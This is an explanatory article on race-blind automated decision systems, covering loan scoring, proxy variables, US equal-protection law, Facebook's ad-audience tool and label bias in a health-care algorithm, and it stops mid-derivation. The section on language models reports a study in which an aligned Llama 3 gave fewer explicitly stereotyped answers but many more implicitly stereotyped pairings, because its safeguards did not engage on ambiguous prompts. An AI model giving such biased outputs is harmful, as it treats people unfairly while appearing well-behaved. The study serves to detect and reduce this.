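# Procedural colour-blindness in automated decision systems and racial disparities

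## What it means to keep race out of an automated decision

Procedural colour-blindness means making decisions about people under a rule that forbids taking their race into account. Software now makes or recommends many of these decisions. Employers use it to rank applicants, lenders to price loans, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. These systems usually work from a score, and their designers usually follow a race-blind rule, under which the model may not take race as an input when it scores a person. Machine-learning papers call this "fairness through unawareness".

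A system that follows the rule can still approve, hire or release members of one racial group far more often than members of another. Such a difference is a disparity, whatever its cause. People disagree about when a disparity is unjust, when it is unlawful, and whether leaving race out of the inputs helps or hinders. Much of the disagreement arises because they mean different things by "colour-blind". Most of the law and evidence comes from the United States.

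### A loan score from start to finish

A hypothetical lender that wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay must first decide what counts as failing to repay. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, points out that a default could begin at one missed payment, at two or at a dozen. If the lender settles on three missed payments within two years, that recorded outcome is the label, which is what the model will predict.

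The lender then collects old loans for which it already knows the label, together with facts it would also know about a new applicant: the share of monthly income that goes to debt (x₁), the number of late payments in the past two years (x₂) and the years spent at the current address (x₃). These facts are the inputs. Training means finding the weights that make the model's predictions fit the old labels as closely as possible. In a logistic regression, one of the simplest models for the job, the predicted probability of default is

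p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃.

Suppose training gives b₀ = −4, b₁ = 3, b₂ = 0.7 and b₃ = −0.1. An applicant who spends 40% of her income on debt, has paid late once and moved in two years ago gets z = −4 + 1.2 + 0.7 − 0.2 = −2.3, so her score p is about 9.1%. The formula doesn't use her race. If the lender approves everyone under a cut-off of 10%, she gets the loan. One more late payment would raise z to −1.6 and p to about 16.8%, and the lender would turn her down.

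The result depends on design choices that another designer might make differently, including the label, the old loans used for training, the type of model and the cut-off. Kim cites research in which drawing a different random sample of the training data changed the predictions for particular individuals. Models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about a substantial number of people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. An applicant at 9.1% could easily get 11% from another model that performs just as well.

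### The stages at which race can stay out

The lender could use data on race at several points in this process, and could exclude it at one point but use it at another.

Before training, the lender could check whether its old loans include enough Black borrowers to give reliable weights, and count some records more heavily if they do not. During training, it could add race as a column beside income and late payments. It could use that column to estimate how much the other inputs stand in for race and then remove that part, so that no applicant's race enters the final score. At scoring, the model could use the applicant's race as an input. When several models perform about equally well, the lender could compare their approval rates by race and consider the comparison when choosing among them. Once the system is running, the lender could audit its results by race.

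According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, programmers usually exclude race both when they develop an algorithm and when they deploy it. The article calls this approach "fairness through blindness". Race-aware methods are those that use data on race to build, correct, choose or audit a model. A lender can combine the two by scoring every applicant without data on race and auditing the model by race once a year.

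Excluding race data entirely does the most harm to auditing. A lender with no data on race cannot calculate its approval rate for Black applicants, so it cannot tell whether it has a racial disparity. Kim reports a consensus among researchers that blinding a model to race does not by itself prevent unequal effects, and adds that discarding the data makes those effects harder to find.

### A procedure, an ideal and an outcome

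Scoring is race-blind if two applicants with identical records get identical decisions, whatever their races. If x is an applicant's recorded inputs, a is race and d(x, a) is the decision, the rule requires d(x, a) = d(x, a′) for every x and every pair of races a and a′. It does not restrict how records differ between groups. Equality of outcomes depends on those differences, because it requires the share of applicants approved to be the same for every race. If a lender approves everyone with a predicted risk under 10%, and 70 of every 100 white applicants and 50 of every 100 Black applicants meet that threshold, it approves 70% of one group and 50% of the other while following the race-blind rule.

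The law does not generally demand equal outcomes either. In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, Nachbar (2021) describes discrimination law as a "side constraint" on how people decide and warns against treating it as a target for results. He considers disparate outcomes mostly legally irrelevant on their own. The effects standard, the legal test of whether a neutral practice harms one group more without adequate justification, gives outcomes more weight than his description suggests, but even under that test an unequal result is only the start of the inquiry.

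Colour-blindness is also a moral ideal, the hope that race will one day not affect anyone's standing. An essay from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, traces the ideal to the abolitionist Frederick Douglass and to Justice John Marshall Harlan. When the Supreme Court upheld racially separate railway cars in *Plessy v. Ferguson* in 1896, Harlan wrote in dissent that "Our Constitution is color-blind, and neither knows nor tolerates classes among citizens." Somin (2026), in *A Colorblind Constitution Is Not Just a Partisan Pet Project*, calls that vision a "moral North Star" of the civil rights movement.

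A person can believe that race should not matter and still object to ignoring it in decisions. Justice Harry Blackmun took this position in 1978, in the first major case on race-conscious university admissions: "In order to get beyond racism, we must first take account of race." Antonin Scalia, then a law professor, answered the next year in *The Disease as Cure*. They disagreed about whether ignoring race now would help achieve the ideal, not about the ideal itself, and choosing a race-blind model is a bet that it would.

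### Two readings of equality

American constitutional lawyers have framed the dispute as one between two readings of the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of "equal protection of the laws". The anticlassification reading forbids the state to sort people by race. The antisubordination reading forbids it to keep a group in an inferior position, and sorting by race is wrong when it does that. Siegel (2011), in *From Colorblindness to Antibalkanization*, describes the first as concerned with individualism and the second with inequalities in group status.

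The legal scholar Owen Fiss set out the second reading as a formal theory in a 1976 article. He held that the clause prohibits any state law or practice that "aggravates or perpetuates the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group". Balkin and Siegel (2003), in *The American Civil Rights Tradition*, credit Fiss with founding the tradition and say its adherents want the law to reform the institutions that keep historically oppressed groups in a secondary status. The two readings often lead to the same result. Driver (2024), in *The Strange Career of Antisubordination*, notes that segregated schools would have been struck down under either reading in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), since segregation both classified Black children and marked them as inferior. The readings lead to different results on affirmative action, which classifies by race but, according to its defenders,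 subordinates nobody.

The anticlassification and antisubordination readings also disagree about the loan score. On the anticlassification reading, a model that does not use race as an input raises no difficulty. On the antisubordination reading, leaving race out settles little, because the wrong lies in what a practice does to a group's position. Fiss (2018), in *The Accumulation of Disadvantages*, restates the point by calling racial discrimination "an instrument for achieving the wrong, not the wrong itself". His example is *Gaston County v. United States* (1969). The county required voters to pass a literacy test, and Fiss takes it to have applied evenly to everyone. The Supreme Court still condemned the test, because Black citizens had attended inferior schools as children and the test extended that disadvantage to voting. For Fiss, an institution can be answerable for passing on a disadvantage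 that another institution created.

In *A Critique of "Our Constitution Is Color-Blind"*, Gotanda (1991) traces the dispute over colour-blindness to the word "race", which he finds the Supreme Court using in four senses: a mark of social status, a neutral label for skin colour or ancestry, a history of subordination that continues into the present, and a shared culture. The neutral label, which he calls formal race, has no connection to wealth, schooling or any other part of a person's circumstances. People who think of race this way see racism only in individuals with irrational prejudices, and attribute statistical gaps between groups to coincidence or to forces beyond an employer's control. The race field in a lender's database is formal race almost by definition, since an engineer can delete that column without altering any other. The columns for address, savings and past credit would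 still reflect race in the historical sense.

Both readings require further judgment to apply. Huq (2024) argues that the rule against racial classification rests on hidden premises, and that courts cannot apply it coherently until those premises are worked out. Antisubordination has a similar problem, because people disagree about what counts as subordination. Driver collects arguments that affirmative action itself demeans the people it is meant to help. Justice William O. Douglas made that argument in 1974, and Justice Clarence Thomas has made it repeatedly. Derrick Bell, who was not a conservative, also made it in 1979. Driver also finds the Court reasoning about subordination in *Plessy*, where the majority denied that separate railway cars implied that anyone was inferior.

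Advocates of colour-blindness and of antisubordination both claim Harlan's dissent. Just before calling the Constitution colour-blind, he wrote "There is no caste here". *The Prejudice of Caste*, an article on the history of that word, treats the dissent as a statement of antisubordination that advocates of colour-blindness later took over. Gotanda is less admiring, pointing out that Harlan also described white Americans as dominant "in prestige, in achievements, in education, in wealth and in power", and expected them to stay so. Harlan's neutrality restricted the government but left private advantage in place.

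### Where the rule comes from

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has covered race since 1976. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, forbids creditors to consider race in any aspect of a credit transaction. For most consumer loans other than home mortgages, it also forbids them to ask about an applicant's race, which leaves many lenders without the data they would need to audit their decisions for racial disparities.

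The second source is constitutional law. Since *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), and more firmly since 1989, the Supreme Court has refused to treat racial classifications meant to help disadvantaged groups more leniently than those meant to harm them. In 2023 it ended race-conscious university admissions in a case against Harvard, in which Chief Justice John Roberts relied on Harlan's words (Onwuachi-Willig, 2023, *Roberts's Revisions*). In a 2026 voting-rights order, a majority of the Court referred with approval to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026, *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*). The Constitution binds only government bodies, so these cases do not directly govern private banks or employers. Civil rights statutes do, and courts tend to interpret them together with the Constitution.

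Designers also leave race out from caution. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes their choices about data as largely free of legal direction, with colour-blindness as the important exception, so it is unsurprising that they take that rule seriously. Kim thinks they often take it too far. She observes that some researchers have assumed the law bans any consideration of race, whereas firms and agencies routinely collect demographic data, and courts have allowed employers to recruit more widely for the sake of diversity, provided that race does not decide who gets the job. Kim was writing in 2022, before the Harvard decision, and the law may now allow less than she describes.

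### Unequal outcomes, proxies and attention to race

Banks and colleagues distinguish three things that people tend to conflate in arguments about biased algorithms. A system may produce racially unequal outcomes. It may do so by relying on proxies, which are inputs that a model uses wholly or partly because they carry information about race. And a person may take the disparity into account in order to reduce it, for instance when choosing among models. On their account, only the third involves a human decision-maker considering race.

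That holds in the ordinary case, where nobody chose the inputs for their racial content. A manager who added an input to screen out Black borrowers would be considering race, and would fall under the intent standard, the legal test of whether somebody made a decision because of race.

Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models, neither of which uses race as an input. Model A approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, while Model B approves 68% and 58%. If the lender picks A without looking at the approval rates, it produces a disparity of 20 percentage points, perhaps through proxies, without anyone having considered race. If it compares the rates and picks B because the gap is narrower, it still scores every applicant without using race, so it still follows the race-blind rule as defined above. But a person has now acted with race in mind, and Banks and colleagues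 believe the Court's colour-blind decisions endanger this kind of choice. Kim would defend the lender on the grounds that no model was the correct one to begin with, so an applicant whom A would have approved and B refuses has not lost anything she already had.

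## How a model without race comes to rely on proxies for it

Model A approved 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and it could have produced that gap in two ways. Its inputs may predict default for reasons unrelated to race and happen to differ between the groups, or the model may put extra weight on some inputs because they are proxies for race. A lender can't tell which of these happened from the approval rates alone, but can with a short piece of algebra that describes what statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

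### The weight that race leaves behind

Suppose an applicant's risk of default is

risk = a + bx + cr,

where x is 1 for people who live in a certain district and 0 for everyone else, and r is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. Then b is the extra risk that goes with living in the district, comparing people of the same group, and c is the extra risk that goes with belonging to group B, comparing people who live in the same place. A positive c need not reflect anything about race as such. Lower savings or less secure jobs would show up in c if the lender didn't record them, and so would records that overstate one group's defaults.

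Now take r away. With only x to go on, the best the model can do is give everyone with the same x their average risk. Let s be the share of group B among people outside the district, and s + d the share inside it. The averages are

outside the district: a + cs

inside the district: a + b + c(s + d)

The weight on x is the difference between these two lines, b + cd. The term cd comes from leaving race out of the model. It is zero only if race adds nothing to the prediction (c = 0) or if the district has the same racial mix as everywhere else (d = 0).

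Suppose groups A and B are the same size, 80% of B and 20% of A live in the district, and risk = 0.05 + 0.02x + 0.04r, where x is 1 for people in the district and r is 1 for members of B. People from B make up 80% of the district and 20% of the population outside it, so the difference d is 0.6. When the model leaves out race, the weight on the district rises from 0.02 to 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.044. People outside the district now score 0.058 and people inside it 0.102. If the lender turns down anyone above 0.08, it rejects everyone in the district and accepts everyone outside it, whichever group they belong to.

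| Applicant | Share of own group | Risk given race and district | Decision using race | Race-blind score | Race-blind decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, outside the district | 80% | 5% | approve | 5.8% | approve |
| A, in the district | 20% | 7% | approve | 10.2% | refuse |
| B, outside the district | 20% | 9% | refuse | 5.8% | approve |
| B, in the district | 80% | 11% | refuse | 10.2% | refuse |

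A model given race would lead the lender to refuse all of B and none of A, whereas the race-blind model leads it to refuse 80% of B and 20% of A. Excluding race therefore narrows the gap a good deal but does not close it. The lender refuses half of all applicants either way, but under the race-blind model, members of A who live in the district are refused in place of members of B who live outside it. The default rate among approved applicants also rises slightly, from 5.4% to 5.8%.

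The score of 0.102 is the default rate in the district, where four people in five belong to B, and any method that fits the old loans well will produce it. The arithmetic involves no search for a proxy, although *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes algorithms that may "seek out" proxies for data withheld from them.

A disparity can also arise without proxying. If c is 0, race adds no information about risk once the lender knows where someone lives, and the risks become 0.05 outside the district and 0.07 inside it. Dropping race then leaves the weight on x at exactly 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.06, the lender again refuses 80% of B and 20% of A. The whole disparity now comes from where people live and from whatever makes the district riskier, so an auditor who looked only for proxies would find none.

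The same algebra suggests a test for auditors who have data on race. They fit the model with and without race and check whether the weight on x changes. In the first example it drops from 0.044 to 0.02 when race is included, so 0.024 of it was acting as a proxy for race. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, traces this approach back at least as far as a report by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, and shows where it fails. Ridge regression, a common method that penalises large weights, splits the weight between two inputs that carry identical information, giving each 0.5 where either alone would have got 1. An auditor will then conclude that whichever input they start with is a proxy for the other. Lasso regression, a related method, may drop either input entirely. Someone who knows the subject has to judge which input matters in its own right.

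### Many weak inputs make a strong proxy

The district was a fairly strong clue to group membership, but a model with hundreds of inputs doesn't need a strong clue. For example, 25 yes-or-no facts might each be true of 60% of group B and 40% of group A, and be unrelated to one another within each group. Guessing someone's group from one fact is then right 60% of the time. Guessing B whenever at least 13 of the 25 are true, and A otherwise, is right about 85% of the time, and the same majority rule with 101 such facts is right about 98% of the time. A regression combines weak clues in a similar way when it adds up its weighted inputs, even if it isn't set up to predict race.

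Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, looked for this effect in real data. They built a deliberately naive model that predicts the rate of violent crime in 1,994 American communities from census and police figures, after removing every variable that measured race directly or had missing data, which left 90 inputs. They then searched the model's components for proxies. A component is a sum in which each input keeps some fraction of its weight, from none to all. It counted as a proxy if both its association with race and its influence on the predictions passed set thresholds. They measured association as the square of the component's correlation with the community's racial make-up (the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents), and influence as the component's variance divided by the variance of the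 model's predictions. An input that correlates with race but barely affects the predictions therefore does not count as a proxy.

In the model of community crime rates, the input most closely tied to race had an association of 0.73. A combination of 58 of the 90 inputs reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. The predictions were also more closely tied to race than actual crime rates were, at 0.65 against 0.48, which Yeom and colleagues describe as the model amplifying the bias. Some of that increase is arithmetic, because a regression's predictions leave out random variation in crime rates, which makes the remaining pattern clearer. The data also describe whole communities, and community averages usually correlate more strongly than data on individuals, so a lender's figures would probably be lower.

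The result for combinations of variables matters more because it explains why deleting the obvious proxies tends to fail. Yeom and colleagues exempted single variables in turn, treating each as a legitimate reason for a disparity, but this made little difference because related variables formed proxies nearly as strong. One component had an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied far more than the predictions did, and other inputs cancelled most of it out. The weight on one variable in such a model therefore means little by itself.

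Removing an obvious proxy can shift weight onto a less obvious one. Suppose the lender deletes the district, but its records also show whether an applicant shops at a certain supermarket. Shopping there has no effect on repayment, but 75% of B and 25% of A do it, regardless of where they live. Without race or district, the model gives the supermarket a weight of 0.026, of which 0.02 comes from race and 0.006 from the missing district. Shoppers score 0.093 and everyone else 0.067, so at the old cut-off of 0.08 the lender now refuses 75% of B and 25% of A. The gap has narrowed from 60 points to 50, but all of it now comes from using an input that has no effect on repayment.

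The lender could keep deleting inputs, but it would have to work out which ones reveal race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* draws on work by the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who simulated credit pricing with mortgage data and found that intuition is a poor guide. A postcode may reveal less about race than an unremarkable input, or than several of them together. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives browsing history as an example of a combination that can reveal a protected attribute. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) also cites the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who wrote that withholding such variables often removes criteria with "demonstrable and justifiable relevance to the decision at hand". If the lender deleted the supermarket input as well, everyone would have the same score of 0.08. That would treat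 the groups equally, but the lender could no longer use the score to distinguish between applicants.

Not every model contains strong proxies. Yeom and colleagues ran the same search on the Strategic Subject List, a score that Chicago's police used to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. They didn't have the model itself, so they fitted a linear model to its scores for about 290,000 people, which explained roughly 80% of the variation. Their model had only eight inputs, including age, gang membership and earlier arrests for violence. No component whose association with race exceeded about 0.04 had much influence, and much of what they found traced back to gang membership. So a short list of inputs can keep proxies weak, but a search for proxies can't show whether those inputs are accurate.

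### What counts as a proxy

Yeom and colleagues could search for proxies because they had chosen a definition of "proxy", but there is no agreed definition. Tschantz compares the definitions that researchers and lawyers have used and concludes that none is clearly right.

The loosest definition counts any input that correlates with race as a proxy. Tschantz points out that nearly every interesting variable then qualifies. His counterexample is a genetic test for the sickle-cell trait, used to predict who will develop sickle-cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, but the test predicts the disease because the gene causes it, so calling it a proxy for race seems odd. Requiring that the model use the input doesn't exclude the test, because a model predicting the disease would certainly use it.

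Stricter definitions are based on why the input is useful. Kraemer and colleagues, whose work Tschantz discusses, count an input as a proxy only if race is more closely tied to the outcome than the input is. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz require that the input be useful at least partly because of its link with the protected group. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), the Federal Reserve requires that the input predict the outcome only through that link. Which of the cases above count as proxies depends on the definition.

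| Definition | District, c = 0.04 | District, c = 0 | Sickle-cell test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates with race and affects the score | proxy | proxy | proxy |
| Less closely tied to the outcome than race is (Kraemer and colleagues) | proxy | not a proxy | not a proxy |
| Useful at least partly because of its link with race (Prince and Schwarcz) | proxy | not a proxy | not a proxy |
| Predictive only through its link with race (Federal Reserve) | not a proxy | not a proxy | not a proxy |

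The Federal Reserve's wording permits using the district in the first column because 0.02 of its 0.044 weight is the district's own effect, even though the other 0.024, more than half, comes from race. Prince and Schwarcz's wording allows a variable to be a proxy to some degree, which fits the algebra better than a yes-or-no test.

Income is a hard case under almost any definition. It correlates with race in the United States, but it also affects whether someone can keep up with loan payments, so b is large and few people would want a lender to ignore it. Yet income can still act partly as a proxy. If two borrowers earn the same and only one has family savings, the one with savings is safer. If the lender doesn't record savings, income will stand in for them, and also for race to the extent that race and savings are correlated. An auditor would have to split income's weight into those parts,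 and the split would depend on what else the model includes.

Postcode poses a different problem because its link with race varies by place. Tschantz imagines an input that has no correlation with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in the state of Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. Whether such an input is a proxy depends on which population the auditor uses, and a firm that sells one model everywhere has no obvious population to choose. Similarly, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* notes that when firms grade their inputs as low, medium or high risk, nobody knows where to set thresholds that work for every group. Some measures also miss an association that holds for only part of a group.

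Courts have not settled the matter either. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* goes through several cases in which judges reached different answers by different routes:

- In *Rice v. Cayetano*, the Supreme Court held that ancestry was a proxy for race when Hawaii let only descendants of the islands' inhabitants in 1778 vote for the trustees of a state agency. It did so while accepting that ancestry and race didn't match perfectly.
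- In *Williams v. Dart*, a federal appeals court found it plausible that neighbourhood and arrest history were proxies for race in Chicago, given the city's segregation and its alleged record of arresting Black residents disproportionately. The court stopped short of saying the same about pending criminal charges.
- In a case against the company Catastrophe Management Solutions, another appeals court held that a ban on locked hair did not amount to racial discrimination, because a hairstyle, unlike hair texture, can be changed.

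Correlation was enough for one court, while immutability mattered to another. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that programmers now make the same kind of decision with less scrutiny, for instance when they remove geography from a model but keep other inputs that track race just as closely. It considers the choice of which correlations matter a moral and political judgment that no statistical test can make. That seems right, but the size of cd is still a matter of fact, which people can agree on even if they disagree about which correlations matter.

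The article also makes a deeper objection, that race and its proxies were never separate. Census officials in the late nineteenth century classified people of mixed Native American and white descent partly by the community they lived in, and courts decided people's race by looking at hair and ancestry. If neighbourhood helped to define race, then correction methods that try to subtract race from neighbourhood, as some do, assume a division that didn't exist historically. The objection counts against any claim to have purged a model of race completely, but less against the narrower claim that a model's weight on an input changed when a recorded race field was added.

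### Facebook's test case

Firms rarely let outsiders see what happens when they drop demographic inputs from a working system, but Facebook did so by accident. Its Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people, called the source audience, and finds similar users. Fair-housing groups sued the company in 2018, and under a settlement the next year it built a second version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job advertisements. The new tool ignored users' age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and postcode, and whom they were interested in, but still matched people by their online behaviour. Facebook has said that it doesn't collect race directly, so the change removed only a few obvious proxies for race.

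Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave both tools the same skewed lists. When the source audience was all women, the old tool delivered an advertisement to an audience that was 96.1% women, and the new tool to one that was 91.2% women. The results for age were similar.

Race was harder to measure, because Facebook doesn't report who sees an advertisement by race. Sapiezynski and colleagues used voter records from North Carolina, which do list it. They built audiences from 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters, then checked how many people from separate lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters were in each audience. To do this, they compared Facebook's estimates of an audience's reach with and without a given list excluded. Excluding the large white list from one audience, for example, cut its estimated reach from 397,000 to 360,000. The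 drop of 37,000 was about 46% of the 81,000 people Facebook could reach on that list.

| Source audience | Tool | Share of the large Black list included | Share of the large white list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this run, the gap was no smaller without the demographic inputs. Across 20 repetitions with fresh samples, it was slightly smaller but remained. Most people in these audiences didn't appear in the voter records, so Sapiezynski and colleagues call the racial result suggestive rather than conclusive.

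An all-Black or all-white source list is also an extreme test. The tool looks for people who resemble the list, so the experimenters had in effect made race the prediction target, and c could hardly have been larger. A lender predicting missed payments should expect a weaker effect. In a more ordinary case, the experimenters played an employer seeking people like its current staff, using Facebook as the employer and guessing its employees' email addresses. Of the people a job advertisement reached in the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% were men, against 54% in an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first group and 15% of the second. That experiment did not measure race.

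The researchers thought a complex system would naturally do this, and they didn't accuse Facebook of building the tool wrongly. But in June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging that it had allowed the tool's algorithm to consider race, religion and sex. The parties settled the same day. Meta agreed to stop using the tool for housing advertisements, pay a $115,054 penalty, and build a replacement under court oversight due to last until June 2026.

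The replacement instead uses surnames and census data to estimate the race of the people who see an advertisement. It compares their racial makeup with that of the audience the advertiser was eligible to reach, and adjusts delivery to bring the two closer. Meta also removed targeting options "semantically or conceptually related" to a protected group. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* objects that this defines a proxy by its name. Meta can still group users by their behaviour, as long as the groups' names don't suggest a race.

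### Language models that lose track of race

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has no column for race that an engineer could delete. Developers instead train it further, a step known as alignment, to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examined how alignment affects racial stereotypes in Meta's Llama 3 by comparing versions of the model with and without it.

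The study used 9,232 prompts of two kinds. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, such as one linking "black" with revolvers. Implicit prompts asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with other words, such as "wallet" and "revolver", or with phrases suggesting guilt or innocence. On explicit prompts, biased answers fell from 49.6% before alignment to 8.13% after it. On implicit prompts, the model paired "black" with the negative option 64.1% of the time before alignment and 91.4% after, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

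Sun and colleagues attribute the rise in bias to the aligned model's tendency not to represent race when a prompt is ambiguous. "Black" and "white" can mean races or colours. When they examined the internal activations of a smaller version of Llama 3, they found that the aligned model tended to represent the words as colours, while the original represented both meanings about equally. They hypothesise that the model's safeguards come into play only when it represents race, so an ambiguous prompt does not trigger them. Consistent with this, the aligned model's bias dropped to 38.5% when the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white".

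Making the model more aware of race reduced both implicit and explicit bias. Inserting activations taken from a prompt that was clearly about race reduced implicit bias in the smaller model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training it on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms cut implicit bias to 42.4%. However, the model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time when the later layers or all layers were retrained, compared with 3.7% when only the early layers were.

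The mechanism here differs from the loan example because no input stands in for race and nobody is being scored. It is also unclear whether the results measure racial bias, since a model that treats "black" as a colour may be repeating old associations between darkness and danger. Sun and colleagues count an answer as biased if a reader could plausibly take it as racial, and someone who prefers a narrower test will see less evidence of racial bias in the 91.4% figure. The drop with names could support either reading. The interventions do establish, for one family of models and two ambiguous words, that pushing the model to represent race reduced the stereotyped answers, whereas the usual approach has been to train such concepts out.

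## How training data carry racial inequality into a model and renew it

The district example assumed that the lender's old loans recorded defaults correctly and that refusing applicants did not affect the records it would later train on. Real training data often violate both assumptions. Leaving out race fixes neither problem, because the race-blind rule applies to the inputs to a score, and these faults are in the records the model is trained to fit.

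### A label that measures the wrong thing

Label bias occurs when the recorded label differs from what one wants to measure, and the mismatch varies by group. The best-documented case comes from American health care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained a commercial system's inputs, its predictions and records of what later happened to the patients. Outsiders rarely get such data for a system in use. Hospitals and insurers use tools of this type to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, they apply these tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

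The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs, along with age and sex, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a score above the 97th percentile marked a patient for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, with data from 2013 to 2015.

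Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Their blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function were also worse. But the score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 the next year and white patients $34,059. Patients with similar spending differed in how ill they were because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments or leaving work, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

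If spending rises in proportion to illness, and a health system spends 80 cents on a Black patient for every dollar it spends on an equally ill white patient, then a cut-off set in dollars will admit a Black patient only when she is 25% sicker than a white patient who just qualifies (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Adding race to the inputs would not have helped. The scores already matched later spending in both groups, so race would have improved the forecast little, and even selecting patients by a perfect forecast of spending would have passed over sicker Black patients.

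To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Even a better model could not have raised it that far, because the swaps relied on patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was meant to predict. For a more practical test, they trained three new models without race, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each.

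| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the Black share. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, a loss to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. For that reason Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of label reasonable. The count of chronic conditions may miss undiagnosed illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor.

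Doctors' review corrected little of this. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, random selection would have given 18.3%, and selecting those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with race still excluded from the inputs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the original model would have passed a conventional validity check, because spending is reliable and well measured. Supervisors' ratings in hiring and arrests in criminal risk scores have a similar weakness when used as labels.

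### Inputs that mean different things in different groups

Even with a sound label, the same input can correspond to different risks in different groups. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this with type 2 diabetes in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*. They fitted two models to data from a national health survey of 18,000 adults that includes laboratory results. Both models used age and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight for height, and one also used race and ethnicity. They assumed that patients benefit from screening when their risk exceeds 1.5%.

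Under the race-blind model, a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5 has an estimated diabetes risk of 1.9%, so a doctor following the model would order a test, but 1.3% of such patients actually have the disease. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 has an estimated risk of 1.15% and would not be tested, although about 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes. Across the whole sample, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have a test that does them more harm than good. The race-aware model avoids these systematic errors.

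The error comes from omitted-variable bias, as did the extra weight on the district in the loan example. There, a lower score got some members of the riskier group a loan, whereas here it keeps them from getting a medical test. Whether a race-blind score helps or hurts a higher-risk group therefore depends on whether a high score leads to help or to a refusal.

Sometimes the weight on an input should differ between groups. Suppose one late payment adds 6 percentage points to the risk of default in group A and 2 points in group B, where late payments more often come from irregular pay dates than from lack of money. Group A makes up 80% of borrowers. The two groups have the same rate of late payments and the same rate of default among people who have always paid on time. A model that doesn't use race gives a late payment the average weight, 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 points, which is 0.8 too low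 for A and 3.2 too high for B. The error is larger for the smaller group because the average is closer to the larger group's figure. Thin credit files can create a similar problem when records are less informative about some applicants than about others.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that doctors may have good reasons to leave race out, such as guarding against the belief that races differ biologically. Their example also uses very few inputs. A model with direct measures of whatever race stands in for would need race less, so a clinic that objects to using race could work on collecting those measures.

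### Accurate scores in an unequal society

Even when the label is right and every input means the same for everyone, groups can differ in their base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome. An accurate model will reproduce that difference in its predictions. Obermeyer and colleagues note that credit scores predict outcomes related to income, and so reflect existing inequalities in employment and pay.

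Take a lender that approves applicants with savings and refuses those without, because savers repay. In group A 70% of people have savings, and in group B 50% do, because earlier lenders refused B's grandparents. The approval gap of 20 points reproduces the gap in savings exactly. What happens to it afterwards depends on how people gain and lose savings. Let s be the share of a group with savings, m the chance that a person without savings acquires them within a generation, and l the chance that a saver loses them. Then

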